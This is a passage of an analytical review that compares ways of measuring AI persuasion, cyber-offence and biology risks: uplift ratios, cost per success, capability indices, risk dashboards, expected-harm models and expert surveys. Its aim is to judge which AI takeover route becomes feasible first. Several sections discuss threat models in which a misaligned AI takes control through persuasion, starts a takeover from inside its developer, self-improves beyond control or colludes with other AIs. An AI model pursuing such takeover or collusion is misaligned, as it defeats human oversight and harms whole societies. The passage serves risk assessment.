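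The ratio suits autonomous cyberattacks poorly because there is no person to help. If the AI carries out the whole attack, the success rate without it is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Using an older model as the baseline doesn't solve this if that model also fails every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy. Testers could calculate a ratio for human attackers who use an AI, but Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure this on Zero Energy.

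Most persuasion experiments have the same problem, because the AI does the talking instead of helping a person persuade. The closest to an uplift trial is an experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters coaching but no help from the AI during the conversations. The debaters' gain was small, a ratio of roughly 1.1, and could be due to chance.

Dividing an AI's persuasive effect by a human's gives a ratio, but this compares the AI with experts, and the ratio depends on the outcome measured. Against professional canvassers, it was about 1.9 for opinions and 3.2 for donations.

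### Cost per success

Money is a natural candidate for a shared unit because attempts in every domain cost something:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Karnofsky proposes a cost-based measure for persuasion. His "tripwires" are capabilities that should trigger strong and possibly expensive safeguards. An AI crosses the persuasion tripwire if it dramatically increases how much professional persuasion achieves per dollar, measured for example by how many people change their vote. He suggests asking persuasion experts to design the best AI campaign they can, then testing it against traditional methods in a randomised experiment.

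Karnofsky's other tripwires use different standards. One for biology is an AI that can advise a college-educated non-expert as well as a human specialist would. One for cyber is an AI that can raise a moderately resourced state's technical operations to the level of the leading intelligence services. He does not try to express these in success per dollar, so his framework doesn't provide a common scale. His tripwires also did not settle which dangers matter most. A later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, lists both cyberattacks and persuasion under the chapter heading "Overrated AI risk".

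*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of cost per changed mind. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the researchers compared Claude chatbots with videos of human advocates and campaign advertisements. On one immigration policy, the chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to measure the cost of getting someone to talk to a chatbot.

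| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots come out cheaper because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of the effect it had in the survey, where people had to watch, but that a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per person. If chatbots also kept 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per person. Even if chatbots keep all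 of their effect, advertising is more expensive than the cheapest chatbot method only if it keeps less than about 2% of its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two differently. Even for 2025, their figures are weak evidence that chatbots were cheaper, though later models may be more persuasive.

The cost also depends on what counts as a success. On Prolific, the cost per person persuaded would be about $18 if measured immediately after the conversation, when the effect is 13 points, and $48 if measured five weeks later. In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about five conversations produced one extra signature. At the same $2.39 per conversation, a signature would cost about $12, although this estimate combines studies from different countries. Attitudes and actions did not change together in that study, so the cheapest way to change minds may not be the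 cheapest way to get people to act.

A persuasion campaign can win its first thousand supporters at a low price and still be unable to win a million. Chen and colleagues estimate that reaching every active American user of Prolific, about 110,000 people, would win 5,500 votes, and that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would win about 57,000. The difficulty was getting people to talk to the chatbot, which cost only about 5 cents per conversation to run.

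Estimates that leave out the cost of finding listeners can be misleading. For example, *Tailored Truths* (2025) calculates that an AI debate costs less than half a cent, about 119 times less than using trafficked scam workers in Myanmar, but this is the cost per debate rather than per person persuaded. The figure might be closer to the real cost for an AI that already had people's attention, such as a popular assistant.

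Cyber costs are easier to collect because testers know how much computing each run uses. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts a cyber-range run at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and $85 with Opus 4.6. These are prices per attempt, and Opus 4.6 never finished "The Last Ones", so its cost per success there is unknown. Help Net Security gives median costs on Zero Energy of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Every completed run succeeded, so these are roughly costs per success on a hardened network with no security team responding to the attack.

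Some cyber benchmarks also assign a dollar value to the result. BountyBench, from 2025, uses real software flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and about $30,000. An AI's successes on tasks of different difficulty can therefore be added up in dollars. But a reward is what an organisation will pay to learn about a flaw, and that amount may be far less than the damage an attacker could do by exploiting the flaw.

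Biology has no comparable figure. The $1.9 million spent on the laboratory trial of novices paid for recruitment, supervision and a control group, so dividing it by the number of successes would not give the cost of producing a virus.

The table below brings the measurements together. An empty cell means that nobody appears to have published a suitable one.

| Metric | Persuasion | Cyber | Biology |
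|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human experts | AI 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters | One task in about 10 minutes, compared with an estimated 12 hours for an expert | About 52% on the virology test, compared with 22.1% for virologists |
| Time horizon at 80% success | | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5; the newest models are at the limit of the test | |
| Uplift ratio | | | 1.42 in a laboratory (0.74 to 2.62); 4.16 on a computer (2.63 to 6.87) |
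| Cost per success | $48 to $74 per persuaded person | $168 or $429 per solved range | |

Only the comparison with experts has an entry in every domain, and those entries are in different units (points, hours and percentages of questions). The two cost entries are in the same currency, but one is for taking over a network and the other is for winning a supporter. Taking over a network costs more, but this doesn't show which of the two brings an AI takeover closer.

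### General ability scales

Another approach is to measure an AI's general ability and treat the three dangerous capabilities as consequences of it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks using item response theory, the method behind CAISI's cyber scale. In its basic form, the expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The software finds the values that best fit all the known scores, then gives each model a single number.

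Like CAISI's scale, the index assumes one underlying ability. This is a reasonable approximation for mathematics, coding and reasoning, where models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Forecasters could then use the index as a common timeline across domains, if they could work out the index value at which each takeover threshold lies. They would still need to link the index to success in each domain, and for persuasion that link may be weak. In the *Science* study, a difference in later training alone changed persuasiveness about twice as much as a tenfold increase in computing power did.

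ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures several abilities on separate scales. It uses written rubrics to grade each test question on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. A model's ability on one of these scales is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile can help predict how the model will do on a new question with known demands.

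This method assumes that the rubrics capture what makes a task hard and that a level on one scale is comparable to the same level on another. Testers could grade hacking tasks and virology questions this way because they have correct answers, but an attempt at persuasion has none, and its difficulty depends on the listener. A high level in understanding minds would suggest that a model has one of the skills needed for persuasion, but would not show how many people it could persuade.

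### One chart, one grade

TakeOverBench shows progress on eight dangerous capabilities together, including cyber-offence, persuasion, political strategy and weapons acquisition. Its front page gives no rule for converting benchmark scores into how close AI is to takeover. Comparing the scores directly assumes that equal percentages mean equal progress. The best models score about 93% on the Cybench hacking tasks and about 52% on the virology test, but that difference may only show that Cybench has easier questions. The site warns that some scores may not perfectly reflect the dangerous capability.

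TakeOverBench also includes takeover scenarios that these three domains don't cover. In one, an AI improves itself until humans lose control, and the only listed requirement is skill at AI development. In another, AIs that already hold powerful positions collude, which requires planning, situational awareness and political strategy.

The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) grades 18 models on the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The software rewords each item and also places it in an invented workplace scenario. Other AI models or fixed rules score the responses, and each score becomes a grade from F− to A+, where a higher grade means safer behaviour. Users can choose between a model's average result and its worst response to each item. Using the worst response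 lowers scores by 14 to 37 points.

These grades mainly describe what a model will agree to do, not what it could do. An extremely capable hacker that refuses every harmful request could earn an A. To bring capability in, the dashboard lets users set a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score and c is the model's score on a general intelligence index. In an invented example, model A has s = 80 and c = 50, and model B has s = 60 and c = 20. With w = 0, A leads by 80 to 60. With w = 0.5, B leads by 69 to 63. The ranking depends on a weight that no experiment can determine, and making that visible is one of the dashboard's purposes. The formula also uses the same general index whether the danger is a virus or a propaganda campaign, so it assumes that general ability makes a model more dangerous in the same way in each domain.

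In the published overview, each developer's overall score is the plain average of its four risk scores, so a point lost on manipulation counts as much as a point lost on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine developers score lowest on manipulation, but this doesn't show that manipulation is the most immediate danger, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and some manipulation items changed meaning when the software rewrote them. A human rater judged that 67% of the sampled manipulation rewrites kept the original harm, compared with 92% for cyber.

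Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and answer questions about it. Twenty said they understood whether a higher score was better or worse, but only ten said they understood what the score does not represent.

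## Risk models and expert estimates that convert capability into harm

Benchmark scores and safety grades describe an AI system, but the harm it causes also depends on how many attackers use it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Expected harm combines these factors in a single number and is the most developed proposal for a common unit.

### Attempts, success and damage

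For one kind of attack, the calculation is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attack 1,000 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and cost each victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If an AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, expected harm rises to $32 million. Only the difference of $22 million counts against the AI, because the rest would have happened anyway:

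added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Other industries already set limits in these terms. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. A limit for AI might specify how many percentage points an AI may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Regulators could write the same kind of limit for a pandemic or a rigged election.

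Koessler and colleagues advise companies not to base decisions mainly on limits on estimated risk yet, because estimates of AI risk are "still highly unreliable". They recommend using these limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. They also warn that a limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates.

Anterola and colleagues adopt expected harm as their unit for cyber and biology. They follow a six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025:

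1. Define a scenario, meaning an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break the attack into steps that a model can represent.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose an indicator, such as a test score, that rises with the danger.
5. Estimate how an AI with a given score changes the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage.
6. Combine the estimates into a figure for total risk.

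The fifth step links test scores to real effects, and any claim about which capability comes first also needs that link. Where records are missing, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting estimates from specialists. The method also uses language models as simulated experts. To combine uncertain estimates, a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times, which gives a spread of possible harms instead of one number.

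### A worked cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues start from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. One is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or access to their accounts. Without AI, they put its yearly harm at

80 million attempts × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion

They then ask what would change if the public could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For phishing, they assume 20% more attempts and a 12% success rate for those extra attempts:

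16 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This assumes that the original 80 million attempts continue to succeed 10% of the time. If the criminals behind them also used the AI and succeeded 12% of the time, all 96 million attempts would cause $115.2 billion of harm. The AI would then have added $35.2 billion, nearly double the result under the first assumption.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
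|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Ransomware or network takeover at large firms | $100 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft and extortion at large firms | $50 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and on software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
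| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale compromise | $12 billion | $0.002 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows are common attacks that need relatively little skill, and they account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion. But nearly every input is an assumption the researchers made before they had evidence to test it. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that low-skill crime dominates because of their choices. Across the range for the baseline total, $100 billion to $1 trillion, the added harm runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. They also left out the simulation step, so the $67.9 billion estimate has no interval that reflects the uncertainty in all its inputs.

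The calculation uses a cyber-range result in only two rows, those for attacks on large firms. In those rows the researchers use a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs. For a model that never completed it, they put the total at about $49.9 billion. Raising the success rate from zero to 60% therefore increases the added harm by only about a third. Most of the total comes from assumptions about fraud and simple malware, which a cyber range doesn't test.

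The researchers also estimated the success rate for large firms by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they used, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Most of the stage estimates came from a study of a different kind of attack, ransomware against small firms.

The total also doesn't account for defenders who use AI. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from the four low-skill rows, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. But the estimated number of attempts may be too low, because the researchers assume that AI increases it by at most a fifth. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a single month in early 2025. If one person can do this, the number of attacks may come to depend more on computing power than on the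 number of criminals.

Access changes the figure even more. For the same model, the added harm is $135.8 billion if anyone can download it, $0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use it, and close to zero if it stays inside the company. The multipliers behind these figures are also the researchers' assumptions. Lowering the estimate as access narrows makes sense for misuse by outsiders, but a misaligned model could start a takeover from inside the company that built it, where the estimate is lowest.

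National-scale compromise, the row closest to a takeover, contributes about $2.4 million of expected harm, roughly one eight-thousandth of the figure for phishing. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model at the level of Mythos Preview gives little help with operations that need rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent. That may be right, but a small improvement on phishing would add more to the total than a hundredfold improvement on national-scale compromise. Expected harm in dollars is therefore a poor indicator of how close a model is to a takeover threshold, even within cyber.

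Their proposed trigger for enhanced safeguards, a completed attack on "The Last Ones", does not depend on these dollar figures, and they state that it would still apply if the harm estimates changed.

### Persuasion counted as cyber harm

As with the FBI's loss figures, the ranking here depends on whether we count fraud as persuasion or as cyber. Phishing and business email fraud add $34.2 billion, about half of the total. Counting them as persuasion would put persuasion ahead of cyber, $34.2 billion to $33.7 billion, while counting them as cyber leaves persuasion with no harm in the table.

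Anterola and colleagues add up the ten kinds of attack as if they were independent, although a stolen password can be the first step in a ransomware attack on a large company. They suggest that a better model would represent how one kind of attack leads to another.

Jackson and colleagues also treat AI-assisted phishing as a cyber risk and propose modelling it with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors linked to it. New evidence about one factor changes the estimates for the others. The factors include more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure, higher message volume and the use of AI to block phishing.

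Persuasion experiments could provide evidence on some of these factors, but someone would first have to test whether an AI that moves opinion by 14 points also gets more people to hand over a password. The petition studies by Hackenburg and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because changes of opinion hardly predicted signatures.

Apart from these frauds, Anterola and colleagues do not model persuasion. Political persuasion would be hard to fit into the formula because its harm doesn't add up one person at a time. A thousand victims of fraud lose about a thousand times as much as one. But if a party needs 10,000 more votes to win an election, persuading 9,000 people leaves the result the same, while persuading 11,000 changes the government. A modeller would have to treat the whole campaign as one attempt and estimate its chance of success. That chance is hard to estimate. Researchers can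 observe millions of phishing messages, but there are few political campaigns of this kind, and each takes place in a different country with different opponents.

### How one hard stage limits a biological attack

As with the steps of a cyber range, the chance of completing a biological attack is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 20% chance of obtaining materials, a 20% chance of producing the agent and a 2% chance of delivering it effectively. Its chance of completing the attack is

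0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500. If an AI made the planning perfect, the chance would only double, to 1 in 1,250. Even if the AI made the first three stages certain, the group would still fail 98% of the time at the last one. This reasoning offers some reassurance about AIs that score well on knowledge tests, because the physical stages could remain hard.

The reassurance is weaker if a group has several ways to complete a stage. With three separate routes for the last stage, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one works is

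1 − (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 0.059

This almost triples the overall chance, to about 1 in 850. Anterola and colleagues think such substitution is possible at two stages, obtaining materials and delivering the agent. A model that gives each of these stages a single route therefore underestimates the risk. The calculation assumes that the group can try every route and that a failure on one doesn't spoil the others, which may not hold if a failure alerts the police.

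Multiplying average success rates can also understate the overall chance of success, because the same groups tend to be good at several stages. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and passes each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other nine always fail. The average success rate at each stage is 9%, and multiplying 9% by 9% gives 0.8%. But the share of groups that pass both stages is 10% × 90% × 90%, or 8.1%. To avoid this error, Anterola and colleagues define each stage's probability for groups that have already passed the earlier ones, and estimate it separately for attackers at different skill levels.

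The hard stages may also become easier. The researchers cite work on laboratory automation and on AI systems that guide people through experiments as signs that AI is beginning to lower physical barriers. None of that work shows an AI carrying out a complete attack, so the barriers remain, but a risk model that treats them as fixed will go out of date.

Anterola and colleagues do not estimate biological harm, the number of attempts, the harm per attack, or the chance of completing all the stages. With almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks, experts would have to estimate how well a hypothetical attacker would do, and nobody could check their answers. For a future threshold, Anterola and colleagues suggest a simulated increase in the overall chance of success, such as a doubling, that comes from the physical stages, but the estimates this would require do not yet exist.

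### Converting deaths into dollars

Cyber harm is usually measured in money and biological harm in deaths. Economists convert one into the other with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. This would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is the total they would pay, $10 million. The US Department of Transportation publishes an official value for judging safety measures. Anterola and colleagues mention the value of a statistical life as a possible way to compare the two domains, but they measure biological harm in casualties to avoid adding another contestable number.

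Some laws set limits in both deaths and dollars. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, covers catastrophic risks, which the researchers summarise as risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Listing these triggers as alternatives doesn't commit the legislature to an exchange rate, but if we read them as equally serious and ignore the injuries, one death is equivalent to $20 million in damage. If we instead value a life at $10 million, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, so the law would be stricter about deaths than about damage.

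The triggers also apply to a single incident, but the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. Anterola and colleagues compare that total with the $1 billion trigger only as an order of magnitude. The extra phishing in their estimate consists of about 1.9 million separate thefts of $10,000, none of which would come near the law's threshold.

The dollar value placed on a life can change which danger looks larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $10 billion, well below the $67.9 billion for cyber. At $70 million per life, it is $70 billion, slightly above the cyber figure. If the chance is 1 in 100, the biological harm is larger even at $10 million per life, and there is almost no data to show which chance is right.

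The value of a statistical life may not apply to disasters on this scale. It comes from people's decisions about tiny risks to themselves, and someone who would accept $100 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death wouldn't accept $10 million to die. Expected harm treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would consider the first much worse, because a society can recover from a thousand deaths but might not recover from a million at once.

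### Whether loss of control fits either unit

A misaligned AI could use persuasion to take control of a society with few deaths and little damage to property or business. Measured in deaths or dollars, the takeover could look smaller than a bad year for ransomware, even though people might never again be able to choose their own government. We could try to put a price on each year of that loss, but the total would depend on how many years we count and how much weight we give to people not yet born.

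Anterola and colleagues do not use expected harm for automated AI research, the domain they connect most closely with loss of control. They judge that nobody can yet model the harm because the situation has no precedent. Instead, they propose a threshold based on speed, which a company reaches when one of its models makes AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times faster than its trend. This speedup measures how quickly dangers might grow, but not which of the three capabilities is closest to its takeover threshold.

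The harm from a takeover is hard to estimate, but this matters less for the order of the thresholds than it seems. If persuasion, cyberattacks and bioweapons all lead to the same outcome, the harm per success is the same for each, and only the chance of success can rank them. The routes would differ in how many people died, but that doesn't affect which one becomes possible first.

Harm also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A phishing gang can carry on after most of its attempts fail. Because cybercriminals make millions of attempts, even a tiny chance of success can cause enormous harm. A misaligned AI that tries to take over and fails may not get another chance, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds matters much more.

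### What 272 experts estimated

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers between rounds after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large damage to democracy or rights.

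| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

These estimates assume that governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI. With cost-effective safeguards, the first two fall to about 12%.

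The study did not compare routes to takeover, and its categories can't be rearranged to produce that comparison. Cyberattacks share a category with biological and other weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" combines persuasion, cyber-offence, weapons development and several other abilities, while "false information" covers errors that an AI spreads inadvertently. The closest comparison comes from a separate question about each expert's three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8% of the lists, and disinformation and influence on 22.1%. These figures suggest that experts take both seriously, but they measure concern rather than probability and don't separate cyber from biology.

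The definition of catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is also uneven across kinds of harm. Treating these thresholds as equivalent values each death at $100,000, 1/200 of the value implied by SB 53. A 20% rise in the world's cybercrime losses would reach the financial threshold. A fraud expert might therefore have imagined a few very bad years for banks and a biology expert a pandemic, and both would have assigned their points to the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

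The percentages may be too high as well. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments were lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of that gap comes from a stricter definition of catastrophe, for example 800 million deaths instead of one million, so we can't tell how much comes from who was asked.

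Earlier forecasts are no better for comparing the three routes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, but that figure is for AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues observe that few surveys have compared one AI risk with another. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of laboratory uplift cover only biology, and Barnes's early estimates compared persuasion with long-term planning. Experts can also disagree within a single domain. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that eight experts disagreed widely about which persuasion scenarios were riskiest, mainly because they disagreed about how effective persuasion is.

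### Probability as a common scale

Probabilities share a scale across domains, since a 10% chance is twice a 5% chance whatever the event. If experts estimate the chance that an AI could take over by 2030 through each of persuasion, cyberattacks and bioweapons, their answers can be compared without converting shifts in opinion into completed attacks. However, the estimates may be based on very different evidence.

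A probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose two estimates are both 5%, but one comes from 5 successes in 100 recorded attempts and the other is a guess that deserves as much weight as a single attempt. One more success raises the first estimate to 6 in 101, or about 6%, and the second to (0.05 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1), or about 53%.

For common events, we can check whether forecasters are accurate. If someone gives many events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them should happen. Cybersecurity experts could test themselves this way on next year's breaches. Nobody can test takeover forecasts this way because no takeover has happened, and a forecaster who is accurate about breaches may not be accurate about a takeover by hacking.

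The method of combining expert estimates can also change the ranking. Suppose two experts each give a persuasion takeover a 1% chance, but for a cyber takeover one says 0.01% and the other says 10%. The ordinary average for cyber is about 5%, so cyber looks five times as likely as persuasion. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is about 0.3%, so persuasion looks three times as likely as cyber. Saeri and colleagues use ordinary averages, which a few very high estimates can raise substantially. They report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

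The chance of harm depends on whether AI has crossed a takeover threshold, whether an AI tries to take over, and what companies and defenders do. A forecast that combines these factors is useful to a government planning for 2030, but we can't use it to work out when a takeover became possible.

Even a separate probability for each threshold would not settle which one AI will cross first. Suppose everyone agreed that AI has a 20% chance of crossing the cyber threshold by 2030 and a 15% chance of crossing the persuasion threshold. With the same figures, the chance that AI crosses the persuasion threshold first by 2030 would be zero if progress in persuasion always trailed progress in cyber, and 15% if crossing one threshold ruled out crossing the other by then. To find out which order experts expect, researchers would have to ask them directly which threshold AI will cross first, using the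 same definition of takeover for all three routes.
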